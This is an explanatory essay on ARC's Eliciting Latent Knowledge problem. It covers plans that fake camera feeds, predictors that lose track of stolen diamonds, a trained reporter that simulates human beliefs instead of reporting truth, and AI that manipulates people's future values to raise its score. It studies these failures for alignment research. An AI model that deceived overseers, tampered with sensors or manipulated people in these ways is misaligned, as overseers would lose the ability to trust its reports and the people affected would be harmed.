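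The opposite mistake does less harm. If the reporter wrongly rejected plan 2, the overseers would fall back on plan 1 and be no worse off than if they had refused unfamiliar plans from the start. But a reporter that rejected every unfamiliar plan would be no more useful than that blanket refusal, so it must be able to approve a plan that nobody understands.

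## Where does the separation stop?

If overseers wrongly believe that living people stood in front of the camera, an honest reporter can deny it. But people have no explanation for most events around them, such as why one leaf fell before another, and put them down to chance. ARC accepts that a solution to ELK would not separate "noise in the environment" from "a clever plan that works for reasons you don't understand". The overseers would have put both down to chance, so the reporter would have no explanation to deny.

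### Why a clever plan can pass for chance

Let *w* be a possible world in the full detail of the predictor's model, and let *h*(*w*) be the part of that world that people have concepts for, such as who is alive, where the diamond is and whether the camera works. An honest reporter bases its answers on *h*(*w*). If two worlds differ in *h*, the overseers can find a question whose honest answer differs between them. For example, the two futures with happy humans on camera differ in *h* because the people are alive in one and dead in the other. If *h*(*w*₁) = *h*(*w*₂), the reporter gives the same answer in both worlds to every question the overseers can ask, even if one world came about by accident and the other by design.

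In the discussion under the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report, Christiano described what happens to everything that *h* leaves out. He wrote that most strange situations still translate into human terms, but the translation obscures some parts that matter for predicting what comes next. Those parts look like noise to people, "perhaps very surprising noise".

A plan can look like chance because every particular series of accidents is unlikely. Suppose ten small things could each go either way on a given day, such as which of two buses comes first or whether a phone call drops. If each is as uncertain as a coin toss, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely ways for the day to go. Someone who could influence all ten, by means nobody understands, could pick the one that led years later to the result they wanted, and the day would seem no odder than any other to people looking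 back.

The overseers might ask whether anyone planned the day's events, but the answer is less useful when the machine itself is acting. Its planner chose the whole plan for its score, so an honest reporter could answer yes about the one accident that does harm and also about many harmless details. But the overseers want to know whether something has influenced them in a way they would not approve of. ARC considers answering this question a more ambitious version of ELK and thinks the methods in its report probably could not handle it.

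### Border cases

In the border cases that ARC works through, the reporter can use names loosely and leave out mechanisms, but it has to report correctly whether the reason people would give is the real one.

Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain altered the electrical field in a neuron. Alice expects no explanation beyond randomness, so the reporter may answer "randomness". She doesn't understand the machines, but she doesn't understand the brain chemistry that usually settles such choices either, and ARC treats the two kinds of ignorance alike. A reporter could report that something beyond her understanding was at work, but it would have to report the same about an ordinary brain.

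Then Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". This time she can explain his answer: he knows it and is inclined to give it honestly. Her explanation refers to something real in Bob's brain, the usual process of recall, even though she doesn't know how that process works. If someone has replaced that part of his brain with a machine that computes the answer and steers his neurons, the reporter must not say that Bob answered "because he learned the answer in school", but it may leave out how the machine works.

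The boundary therefore depends on what people know. A neurologist who expected a certain pattern of activity behind a free choice might ask a question that exposes the machines that made Bob say 7. Even Alice has some expectations about random numbers. If all ten numbers were equally likely, Bob would say 7 ten times in a row only once in ten billion tries, so machines that made him do it would contradict her explanation. Her explanation would still hold if the machines acted only once, on the day when the number decides who gets a job. ARC does not even ask the AI to mention machines that fill a person's neurons and could influence them but are currently doing little.

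Theohrase "the same chair" becomes unclear if someone replaces the chair one tiny piece at a time between 7:05 and 7:06, rather than swapping the whole chair for a lookalike. The reporter may then say either that it is the same chair or that it isn't, but it still must not say that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it.

The ship of Theseus is an old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced its parts over many years. ARC doesn't much care how the reporter answers, but the reporter has to get right why the ship looks the same, which is that people tend to choose new parts like the old ones. The same puzzle arises for the diamond if a thief replaces its atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years. This is not a central example of the robberies a reporter should reveal, as quickly stealing the diamond and leaving a fake would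 be. The owner still has a diamond at the end, so getting this case wrong would be a poor reason to reject a method.

A person is harder to judge. Eating and breathing replace much of the matter in a body over the years, so new atoms alone are no sign of harm. If machines replaced a woman's neurons one by one, people might disagree about whether she was the same woman. But she would not have merely aged in the usual way, and the reporter would have to answer "no" if asked whether she had.

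The reporter may also answer either way when asked whether a strawberry that an AI made from scratch is really a strawberry, but it must not say that the object came from an ordinary plant. If the AI used methods completely alien to people, the best available explanation may be that "the atoms randomly coalesced into a strawberry". If the AI instead built a plant with the right DNA and picked the strawberry from that, it is unclear whether the plant counts as a strawberry plant, and people have to ask where the plant came from. ARC contrasts this with methods that would learn to classify patterns of atoms, which would have to decide whether the manufactured object is a strawberry. Someone who traces the object's history can leave that question open.

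Illness blamed on miasma is the least clear case because people's own explanation is wrong. A reporter that blames miasma for a real flu outbreak, but not for a poisoning, may never mention viruses. This could do harm, because people who hear that miasma was present may open the windows, which helps a little, and then sit beside a coughing guest. ARC considers the right answer here a question for philosophy rather than machine learning, because people's idea of miasma is too vague to support clear statements.

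### Harms that leave everyone alive and apparently well

People who look at themselves a day from now can check that they have eaten and that nobody has shot them, but ARC points out that they can't necessarily check that everything is going well. They may have talked to someone who manipulated them into a position they would not really endorse, or who played on their emotions in a way that changes their later conclusions.

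In ARC's main example of such subtle manipulation, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible to exist carefully chooses a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are great and spends a lot of time making them. On reflection, the viewer considers this an excellent outcome and can find nothing wrong with any of the thinking that led to it.

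The overseers would not find anything wrong either. If they asked, an honest reporter would tell them that the viewer was alive and the same person, five years older, and that nobody had held the viewer captive or taken control of the viewer's neurons. The viewer did watch an advertisement, but people watch advertisements every day. The ordinary explanation is true at every step, so the reporter would confirm it.

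The overseers could ask in advance whether the advertisement will lead the viewer to make paperclips, and they might dislike the answer. But people often adopt views that their younger selves would have disliked, and some of those changes are improvements. If the overseers rejected every plan that led to an unwelcome change of mind, they would block the advertisement but also prevent people from learning.

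A virus could have the same effect without persuading anyone. ARC imagines one that alters a person's behaviour very subtly, with few effects that anyone could observe soon, but completely changes the person's long-term values. People know what viruses are, so the overseers could ask about infection, but they would learn little from a yes because healthy people carry many viruses. If they asked whether the virus would make anyone ill this year, the honest answer would be no. They would need to ask whether it will damage people's judgement, but people don't have a clear enough idea of good judgement to say exactly what that means.

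This kind of harm can happen without an attacker. Humans are adapted to air of a certain composition and pressure. ARC imagines a slight change in the air that has no immediate effect but makes people lose their way over a long time. The consequences might be too subtle and too unlike anything in our experience for an outside observer to see that something was wrong.

These harms weaken the case for narrow elicitation, which is that people who stay safe can settle the harder questions later. They can't do that reliably with damaged judgement. The machine may even gain from causing the damage. In the wider scheme that ARC sketches, the machine acquires resources and keeps options open for people, then predicts how happy future people will be with the result. Manipulating those people into being happy may be much easier than making money for them in a competitive economy.

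The town with three plans shows how a manipulative plan could win. Plan 2 used an unfamiliar defence and kept people alive 99 times in 100. Suppose a fourth plan raises this to 99.5 times in 100 by also spreading a virus. The virus makes residents more cautious at first, but after ten years they are willing to believe whatever the machine tells them. A happy picture would show living people, so the honest answer is yes, and the plan's camera score of 0.995 beats plan 2's 0.99. The overseers would choose the fourth plan for the extra half a percentage point of safety, and would then lose the ability to judge what happens afterwards.

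ARC hopes to catch such harms by comparing many possible futures that look equally good to people now, and distrusting conclusions that people reach in only a few of them. It does not plan to catch these harms by questioning the reporter.

### What the predictor does not know

An honest reporter can also give a wrong answer because the predictor doesn't have the right one. The essay *Is ELK enough?* describes how this could happen even when the question is clear and the plan contains all the information needed to answer it.

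The essay describes a plan that tampers with every sensor until the plan ends, so that the sensors show what they would have shown if the machine had done nothing. It calls this "going into the matrix". A thorough predictor would then track two diamonds, the physical one and the imaginary one that appears in the sensor data. But the physical diamond can no longer affect any reading, so a predictor could save computation by dropping it and reusing its internal variable for the imaginary one. If the owner then asks whether the diamond is in the vault, a perfect translator reads that variable and answers yes, even if a thief has taken the real diamond.

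Asking whether anything has tampered with the sensors helps the owner here. The predictor can leave the physical diamond out of its calculations only because it predicts that the tampering will last, so an honest reporter should be able to reveal the tampering. Insisting on a clear yes does not protect the owner, because the wrong answer is a clear yes.

*Is ELK enough?* then describes a plan that might also get past this question. The machine builds a "child" AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't foresee what the child will do, but it can foresee that the camera will keep showing a diamond, just as someone playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can't predict his next move but can predict losing. A lazy predictor might stop tracking both the diamond and the sensors once the child exists, and an honest reporter might then say that both are fine. The owner would have to ask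 whether the plan builds an AI that could tamper with the sensors.

In each case some question seems to reveal the danger, but the questions get further from what the owner wants to know. The essay warns that there may be many more such cases, and that the owner would have to think of the right question for each. It argues that lazy predictors are possible, efficient and accurate, but not that they are likely.

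There is some reason to expect a good predictor to keep tracking the real room after the tampering. A commenter under the Alignment Research Center's announcement argued that a predictor that stops doing so will make worse forecasts, because something in the real world might disrupt the tampering and reveal that the diamond is missing. For example, a power cut might switch off the fake picture. Ignoring the real room would leave the forecasts just as accurate only if the tampering were certain to last.

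Christiano added in the same exchange that the model knows about the tampering in the sense that it caused it and reasoned about it to predict the change. He was provisionally willing to have people examine a plan's whole course instead of just its end, as long as the earlier stages looked bad to them. This suggests that the owner should ask about every stage, since even a lazy predictor has to work out that the sensors are about to stop showing the room. A child AI makes that harder, because the change then depends on actions the predictor can't foresee.

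A commenter on *Is ELK enough?* asked why the predictor's ignorance would be dangerous, since an AI can't exploit what it doesn't know. The author replied that the planner is separate from the predictor, so it might know things the predictor doesn't. Another comment compared this to plagiarism, which is easy to commit but hard to detect from the finished text. The discussion then turned to a design in which the planner, predictor and reporter share most of their computation, so the reporter can draw on nearly everything the planner has worked out. The author agreed that the essay's examples would not really apply to that design and concluded that the essay showed a difficulty for ELK without access to the planner.

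In the simplest version of ARC's machine, the planner is a brute-force search with no knowledge of its own. ARC notes that a more realistic planner would contain other learned models, and that in practice ELK would matter for each of them. But even a brute-force search can select a plan that makes the predictor lose track of the diamond. The search keeps the best-scoring plan among those that get a yes, and a plan like this can be among them. It can find one by trying enough plans, just as it can find one that fakes the picture.

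The predictor's ignorance also matters when someone else is manipulating people. An AI that has no idea an adversary might exist can't defend people against one. ARC thinks the most likely case may be an AI that can reason in general terms about an adversary and its possible aims, but can't work out any of the particular actions the adversary is considering. Such an AI might warn people that someone is probably trying to make them value paperclips, but be unable to say which advertisement to avoid.

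### Worlds too strange to judge

Even an honest reporter with a well-informed predictor needs a question that has an answer. A reader commenting on the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announcement distinguished two problems. The first is that people may be unable to tell from their observations what state the world is in. The second is that the world may be so strange that people would need further judgement and deliberation to decide what the answer should be. Christiano agreed that the distinction was real and said ARC was working on the first problem, but he did not want to sort whole worlds into ordinary and strange ones. He wrote that questions about a normal room are easy and questions about a crazy room are hard, but that in reality the normal and crazy parts are much more mixed up. A question may therefore have a clear answer even in a world where most other things are baffling.

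Mark Xu went further and wanted the AI to answer questions about diamonds "no matter how alien the world gets", because the world might become strange much faster than people could learn to understand it. People could then use clear answers to simple questions to reward AI systems for giving them "a locally understandable environment in which to deliberate".

Ramana Kumar doubted that a question could be unambiguous if no observations would settle it. He suggested that some observations are merely out of reach, for example because people might first have to disable nanobots that filter what they see. Charlie Steiner had no problem with a list of judgements at which humans are basically competent, but he objected to assuming that they are competent at every judgement of interest until something goes wrong.

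ARC replies to this worry in its report that once it is ambiguous whether humans are alive, healthy or happy, "something has already gone wrong", so the AI does not need to answer correctly in ambiguous cases. Researchers at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had long been interested in the problem of translating between an AI's concepts and people's. Past discussions often asked for a translation robust enough to judge actions that push the world into unfamiliar states. ARC deliberately narrowed the problem by setting such cases aside.

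The reply is a sensible reason to reject strange plans when people have an ordinary plan to fall back on, but it is not always true. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient, stop the heart and the flow of blood for perhaps half an hour, and then revive the patient. Someone who saw only that half hour might well be unsure whether the patient was alive, even though the operation was going as it should. The overseers could ask about the patient's condition a week later, but that would not help if the strange condition were permanent.

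A bigger difficulty is that the overseers have to find out that a case is ambiguous. The narrow version of ELK requires the reporter to answer correctly in clear cases, but not to flag ambiguous ones, so a reporter that said "yes, everyone is well" in a borderline case would still meet that standard. A planner searching for plans that get a "yes" could then end up choosing from the borderline cases, where Steiner expected trouble.

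Asking about history reduces this problem. If the world starts out ordinary and ends up strange, something unusual must have happened along the way, unless ordinary changes alone produced the result. For each day, the overseers could ask whether anything beyond normal ageing and ordinary life had changed people. If machines replaced a few neurons a day, the honest answer would be yes, however small each change was. But the question would not detect the change in a town whose residents spent a little more time each year in front of pleasant screens until they did almost nothing else, because each day would look like ordinary life.

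Another problem with the reply is that, although ambiguity may show that something has gone wrong, a clear answer does not show that things have gone right. For example, the viewer is clearly alive, healthy and happy even though he or she devotes years to paperclips.

Finally, people may have no ordinary plan left. ARC describes how an AI could act for people while they work out what they want, and assumes that keeping them safe and relatively happy is relatively easy, even while the AI carries out complex plans. Suppose instead that a plague will kill everyone unless machines replace part of each person's brain. Something has certainly gone wrong, but the overseers still have to choose, and they can't learn from the reporter whether the people who come out of the treatment will be the same people who went in.

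## Can the harms that the report misses be avoided in another way?

ARC proposes to prevent harms like the virus that makes the town's residents credulous by changing the machine's goal, so that altering people in ways they did not ask for would not help achieve it. ARC does not expect the reporter to reveal such harms, but if the proposal works, narrow answers might still be enough for safety.

### Leaving the hard questions to later people

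Overseers can't learn from a narrow reporter how good a plan's long-run consequences are. ARC therefore wants today's people to judge only what happens to them over roughly the next 24 hours, and leave the rest to people who have had longer to think.

This is a form of indirect normativity, which EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Christiano tried to make the idea precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) by defining the machine's goal as the output of a program that would take an extremely long time to run. He later worried that an AI might be able to gain power but not to reason about such an abstract goal. The program also relied on the decisions of hypothetical people very unlike real ones. The newer version uses easy predictions about people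 and predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI would need to make anyway.

Suppose the AI acts for one person, Ana. In a simplified world without chance, the procedure would be:

1. The AI considers many possible futures, such as one in which it locks Ana's door tonight and one in which it doesn't. Most of them contain a version of Ana as she would be tomorrow.
2. Ana questions the reporter about these people. If one has eaten and another has missed a meal, she will probably prefer the one who has eaten. She picks the person she would most trust with later decisions. This is usually a version of herself, but she may choose someone else if she is about to die or thinks that person is wiser.
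3. The chosen person picks the next delegate in the same way. She doesn't exist yet, so the AI predicts what she would say.
4. After a great many rounds, the AI predicts how much the last delegate would like the result of each action open to it today, and chooses an action on that basis.

Someone who has had almost fifty years to learn about that future world decides whether it will be good in fifty years, so Ana never has to decide that today.

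The AI only has to know that future people will be unhappy if they end up powerless, without predicting those later opinions in any detail. A trustee may not know whether a child will want to study medicine or open a bakery, but knows that the child will need the money either way. Similarly, the AI would keep Ana safe, gather resources and influence that she can use for many purposes, and wait. An answer in *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, an online discussion, stresses that this does not replace people working out what they value. People should decide when and how AI takes part in that process, without pressure to deploy it early to stay competitive.

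Small mistakes could add up along the chain. Suppose each day's choice has a 1 in 10,000 chance (an invented number) of setting Ana on a course from which she never recovers. She would have about a 69% chance of still being on a good course after ten years, but less than a 3% chance after a century. ARC replies that people already run this risk, because everyone's choices today shape the person who will choose tomorrow. That is fair, but the proposal weakens a check that exists in ordinary life. Christiano has pointed out that communities with bad habits of thought normally lose ground to communities with more accurate views. If AI systems protect everyone from competition, a community could stay wrong while controlling vast resources.

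### What has to be true for this to work

ARC describes all this as a rough proposal, neither fully precise nor necessarily desirable, meant to show why narrow answers may be enough. It depends on several assumptions:

- The AI can fairly easily keep people safe and reasonably happy while it carries out complex plans to gain influence.
- People are content for AI systems to provide the basics, by today's moral standards, and otherwise mostly wait. Providing the basics doesn't stop the AI from acquiring resources.
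- The AI can reason about what people want and will say, at least at the level of ARC's own report.
- The people in the chain are basically reasonable and can follow arguments of that difficulty too.

The assumptions about safety and waiting come from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). In it, Christiano supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence.

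Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, objected in the comments that an AI which respects people's short-term wishes will also respect their mistakes. He argued that unaligned AIs could exploit those mistakes, and that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that he had in mind a short-term wish something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than "start a car company". Wei Dai suspected Christiano of relying on narrow wishes when arguing that the AI would be safe and on much broader ones when arguing that it could compete. Christiano replied that he meant what users would want on reflection, since users often can't tell at the time whether they are still in control.

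That reply makes the AI more competitive, but the AI then acts on its own estimate of what Ana would want after reflection. If something has manipulated her, that estimate may be wrong too.

### One advertisement in a thousand

Delegation alone does not protect Ana from a marketer whose ten-second advertisement leads a viewer to devote years to paperclips. Ana sees nothing wrong with the version of herself who has watched the advertisement, and neither do the later versions. The last delegate loves paperclips, so the AI concludes that it should help make them.

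ARC's remedy uses the fact that this kind of manipulation is rare unless someone selects for it. As an invented example, suppose Ana might see any one of 1,000 similar advertisements tonight and doesn't mind which. Five years later, she would rate a future full of paperclips at −10 if she had watched any of 999 of them, and at +100 if she had watched the remaining one. If the marketer picks that one and the AI uses only the rating from the Ana who saw it, the paperclip future scores +100. If the AI instead averages the ratings from all 1,000 possible versions of her, the score is (100 − 999 × 10) ÷ 1,000 = −9.89, which gives the AI a reason to keep her away from that advertisement.

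Ana only has to find out that she is about to do something she would dislike in most of the futures that look equally good to her now. Nobody has to understand how the advertisement works or know that it is manipulative.

We can also calculate how suspicious such a rare result should make us. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a paperclip marketer controls tonight's advertisement and would pick the one that works. Otherwise, the choice is random, and that advertisement has a 0.1% chance of appearing. If it appears, the probability that the marketer chose it is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 91%.

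The result depends on how the AI combines the ratings. If the converted Ana rated the paperclip future at 1,000,000 instead of 100, the average would be about +990, and her rating would outweigh those of the 999 versions who disagreed. The AI would need to cap the ratings or give each version one vote. ARC acknowledges that combining the views of many possible delegates raises difficult questions, but believes they can be resolved.

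The same method could help the town. Suppose 1,000 viruses would each make residents cautious enough to gain the extra half a percentage point of safety, and only one would also make them credulous ten years later. Averaging removes the machine's incentive to choose that virus, because the credulous residents' praise would barely affect the average. But if every virus that makes people cautious also makes them credulous, all the futures that look equally good today end in praise for the machine, and the result still gets a high average rating.

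### Good arguments are rare too

A reader asked Christiano why this method would not also filter out a friend's good argument. Suppose in one of 1,000 conversations Ana might have this evening, a friend mentions something that convinces her, rightly, that she has been treating her employees badly. The numbers are the same as for the paperclip advertisement, so the average would discard her new view.

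Christiano agreed that the method would filter out any outside influence that greatly changes Ana's values, unless she specifically wants it. She wants to eat food rather than a random collection of atoms, so the AI need not average over everything she might swallow. She could also decide whose arguments she wants to hear. But if she can't tell whether a friend is being helpful or manipulative, ARC's method won't help her find out. He suggested that people might reflect separately until they are wise enough to judge, talk only to those they trust, or agree early on not to use powerful AI advisers.

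In another discussion, he compared this to a whitelist of the influences that people have chosen to allow. He admitted that such a list may be hard to write. People's views develop in society, where others compete to influence them, and welcome influence can be hard to separate from manipulation that AI advisers make possible.

This is a real loss, because people often change their minds for the better by accident, after a chance meeting or a book they picked up at a station. But it seems smaller than the harm of lasting manipulation, because Ana can still look for arguments about how to treat her employees. If she had been manipulated into loving paperclips, she would see nothing to look for.

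### Adversaries the AI cannot follow

Averaging is easiest when the AI chooses among its own actions, because it has already considered the alternatives. When someone else picks the advertisement, the AI also has to consider what that person might have done instead.

Christiano noted that two manipulators with the same aim could defeat a careless comparison. Suppose a second marketer will also show Ana an advertisement that converts her. If the AI varies only the first marketer's choice, Ana ends up loving paperclips in all 1,000 cases, and the result looks normal. If each marketer has 1,000 options and the AI varies both choices, she is converted in only 1,999 of the 1,000,000 combinations, or about 0.2%. Christiano hoped to vary everyone's decisions. He wasn't sure this was realistic, but thought it wasn't much harder than varying one person's.

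This is harder if the AI cannot match the adversary's reasoning and knows only that someone is probably trying to make Ana value paperclips. ARC hopes that the abstract reasoning behind this forecast can also estimate what she would have thought otherwise. The chess player in *Is ELK enough?* reasons similarly, expecting to lose to Magnus Carlsen without foreseeing his moves. That player can also guess, without naming a move, that a game against a neighbour would have gone better. But ARC is comparing different actions that one adversary considered, which is more like asking how the game would have gone if Carlsen had chosen another move he was considering. ARC calls its hope plausible but far from certain.

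Even an honest reporter may not have the answer. The predictor is trained to forecast what will happen, which doesn't directly reward it for working out what Ana would have thought after an advertisement she never saw. ARC argues that an AI that plans far ahead must consider such alternatives at least implicitly, but accepts that getting the answers out may require a further step beyond ELK, so this could remain an open problem even after someone solves the narrow version.

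The chain of delegates raises a similar difficulty. A reader pointed out that the chain might lead to a person in a very improbable future, which an AI would not need to understand to gain power. Christiano wanted the delegates to be as similar as possible to the people who will actually exist, partly because an AI may be unable to reason well about very strange delegates.

### Pleasing future people instead of serving them

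The AI itself may manipulate people if making future people easier to please raises a plan's score. ARC proposes that people in one possible future judge a different one, relying on the AI's predictions and the reporter's answers. Making the people in future A delighted with everything would then not improve A's score, because people from future B would be judging it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why the choice of judge matters. In its example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure scores +100. An AI that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps and gains more the longer it continues, so it will always choose to convert him.

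Judging everything by a person's initial preferences causes a different problem. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns what he wants, the AI will keep him one. A therapy chatbot could encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that its user would later have questioned. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical, often allowing only inaction.

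ARC's chain tries to avoid both extremes by letting people change one day at a time, with each version choosing the next. Carroll and colleagues did not prove that every such compromise fails, but they found that a different story about the same mathematical example can make the AI's influence seem desirable. The friend's good argument raises the same problem, since a calculation that uses only the numbers can't distinguish teaching from manipulation.

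Having outsiders judge a future also creates problems. The outsiders may not want what the people living there want. If the future is too strange for them to understand, they may be tempted to ask whether its inhabitants seem happy, which would again reward the AI for manipulating those inhabitants. People may also be unwilling to report that something went wrong in their own past. If their report would lead the AI to choose a different past, they would never exist, so selfish people might say that all is well. Christiano did not know how to handle this.

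### When the rare case is the healthy one

Averaging can give the wrong verdict even when nobody is manipulating people. Suppose people could breathe any of 1,000 mixtures of gases (another invented number) that seem equally pleasant at first. Over many years, 999 of them slowly damage people's judgement, until they approve of things they would once have found absurd. Only normal air keeps them sane. If the AI averages over all 1,000 mixtures, it treats the sane people's conclusions as the odd ones, just as it did with the paperclip enthusiast's.

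ARC responds by treating the average as a default that good reasons can override. One such reason is that a situation closely resembles the conditions to which humans are adapted. For example, the AI can notice that humans have always breathed normal air and give more weight to people who breathe it, even if it doesn't know how unfamiliar air damages the mind. When it is unsure, it could shield people from some changes or agree with other AIs to introduce them slowly.

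ARC rejects a simpler rule that would favour whatever happens when nobody intervenes, because that default may already contain a skilled manipulator. If Ana does nothing, for example, the default is tonight's advertisement. ARC seems right to reject this rule, but the better rule still requires someone to judge which features of ordinary life keep human thinking healthy. That judgement is fairly easy for air but much harder for advertising, which has surrounded people for so long that a marketer could argue an evening without it is unnatural.

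ARC sees the danger from new environments as a general challenge of rapid technological change rather than an alignment problem in itself. No intelligent opponent is trying to exploit each mistake, so ARC expects that slow, cautious change and fairly simple reasoning may be enough at first.

### Later work on the idea

Some later criticism concerns the people the AI would obey. In *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, a commenter worried about values that people hold but wish they didn't, and about people who truly want to hurt others to get ahead. Neither delegation nor averaging removes these values or desires if most versions of a person share them. The proposal depends on those people becoming wiser, but some may choose delegates who will not.

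*Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes an approach close to Christiano's whitelist. It gives a central role to meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about how a system may change them. These preferences limit how far the system may shift someone's beliefs or wants, and whether it may shape what that person comes to care about. People could set such limits without understanding how each advertisement works, but someone would still have to tell when the system had crossed them.

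Even in ordinary experiments, a good change of mind can be hard to tell from a bad one. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that some participants considered fewer features of each moral scenario in later sessions. They may have stopped considering all the information, in which case an AI should perhaps ignore the change, or they may have settled on well-formed views that it should follow. Their later choices could look the same in either case.

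The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has done little with the proposal since 2021. In ARC's overview of its research, Mike Winer, speaking for himself, still favours a local version in which the AI keeps users safe, helps them learn and leaves hard questions to their future selves. He calls the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good a real technical problem. But he also thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is choosing what to align an AI to, and he expects it will be years before ARC can test methods for making that choice.

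## Why might a trained reporter say what people would believe instead of what is true?

An honest reporter could distinguish the future in which people are safe from the one in which everyone is dead, but developers would first have to train one. The obvious method is to train it on questions that people can already answer. Christiano and colleagues imagine many practice cases in which a weak AI runs the vault. The AI's plans are so simple that people who watch the video and read the list of actions understand everything that happened. It may sometimes tamper with a camera, but so clumsily that anyone would notice. People answer questions about each case, and the reporter learns to give the same answers.

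The developers then hope that the reporter will stay honest when a much stronger AI runs the vault and people can no longer follow its plans. It might, because the predictor has already worked out what is happening, and putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer. But a reporter that worked out what people would conclude from the video would also give the right answer in every practice case.

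### Two reporters with the same training record

ARC explains the difference with two Bayes nets. One is the predictor's, and the other represents the beliefs of a person, who also works out from a video what probably happened in the room. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The person's might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

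A direct translator starts from the predictor's variables. It finds the point in space where the diamond is, checks which of the person's options covers that point, and answers accordingly. A human simulator uses only the actions and the video, including the footage the predictor forecasts. It works out what someone who saw the actions and video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

Let *z* stand for everything the predictor has computed about a case, and *v*(*z*) for the part that people can see. The translator answers *T*(*z*), where *T* puts *z* into human terms. The simulator answers *B*(*v*(*z*)), where *B* gives the conclusion a person would draw from what they see. Training compares both answers with people's own. When people fully understand a case, *T*(*z*) and *B*(*v*(*z*)) are the same.

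| What happened | What people conclude | Translator: "Does the video show living people?" | Simulator: the same question | Can people label the case correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are alive and the camera works | They are alive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone is dead, and the edge of a screen is visible in front of the camera | The video is a fake | No | No | Yes |
| Everyone is dead, and the fake is perfect | They are alive | No | Yes | No |

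The simulator and the translator give different answers only for the perfect fake, and people cannot use that case to correct the simulator. If they unknowingly included it in training, they would label it "yes" and penalise the translator for correctly answering "no".

With a human simulator, the town's overseers would lose the protection that an honest reporter gave them. The simulator would approve the plan that lets everyone die and fakes the camera feed, and that plan's camera score of 0.999 would beat the two real defences. More questions would not help, because the simulator would answer each one as a person watching the video would, whether the overseers asked if the camera was working, if anyone had tampered with it, or if these were the same people as yesterday. It would reject clumsy fakes but approve perfect ones, so the planner's search would end up selecting for fakes that convince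 people.

Training could produce the simulator without any intent to deceive, because the answers in the training data come from people watching videos, so in one sense a model of that process is the correct model of the data. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would produce the simulator or a truthful reporter, and that uncertainty is enough for the method to fail their worst-case test.

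Language models can face a similar choice between what is true and what sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which a model first sees examples that are obviously true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then has to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that learned from the examples to judge by what sounds true will do badly. As pre-training went on, models switched back and forth between the two rules instead of steadily improving. The test involves no sensors or trained reporter, but it shows that easy examples can fail to determine which rule a model learns, and that further training on text may not determine it either.

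### Harder practice cases

Developers could look for cases that the simulator gets wrong and the translator gets right. For instance, a human operator could run the vault, try to fool a human observer, and then label the case. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. The observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds that the operator used none of them, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates this observer will score worse in training because its answer won't match the operator's label.

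But a better simulator could check all hundred weaknesses before answering. It would miss the trick only when the predictor had missed it, and then the translator would miss it too, so the two reporters would again perform equally well. Later, the strong AI might corrupt the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no human knows about. The simulator would fail to report this because nothing in a person's understanding of the world would suggest it.

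Other AI systems might teach people about transistors so that those people could label harder cases. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that these assistants are honest and work well, but they worry about how much computation the teaching would take. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, makes many small adjustments that reduce a network's errors, and nobody needs to understand the adjustments. It may produce some knowledge with much less computation than any process that people can follow. For example, a model that explains why a protein folds as it does could take far more computation to train than one that only predicts its shape. ARC wants a method that adds little to the computation needed for training, so the assistants may run out of computing power before they have taught people everything the predictor has learned.

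A more speculative proposal, imitative generalisation, is meant to avoid this gap. It searches for the change to people's beliefs that would let them predict the videos best, then has people label cases using the new beliefs. Even if this search worked perfectly, the best beliefs for predicting videos might not be about diamonds, robbers or people. Someone who adopted them could predict every video and still be unable to say whether anyone was alive.

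### When the AI's concepts differ from people's

ARC calls this an ontology mismatch, a difference between the basic concepts the AI and people use to describe the world. It gives a precise example using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes to life, and every other cell is dead in the next step.

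In ARC's version, the inhabitants of this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They explain what they see with a short list of objects. One kind has size 5 and drifts diagonally, and another has size 13 and moves in a straight line at twice the speed. The predictor tracks every cell and applies the rules, without a list of objects.

If someone asks whether a drifting object is at a certain place, the translator has to match the inhabitants' word to the pattern of cells it refers to, then look for that pattern. The simulator adds up the live cells in each block and predicts what an inhabitant who saw those totals would believe. If some other arrangement of cells produced the same totals, the simulator would report an object that wasn't there.

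Real mismatches may be harder to describe. An AI might think in atoms where people think in solid objects. ARC finds this example useful but not very likely. An AI might instead forecast society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any particular person wants or believes. ARC worries most about a mixture that is neither more detailed nor more abstract than human thinking, and that people would not recognise as concepts at all. Whether future models will be like this is an open question, and ARC also considers it plausible that AI will think in fairly familiar terms.

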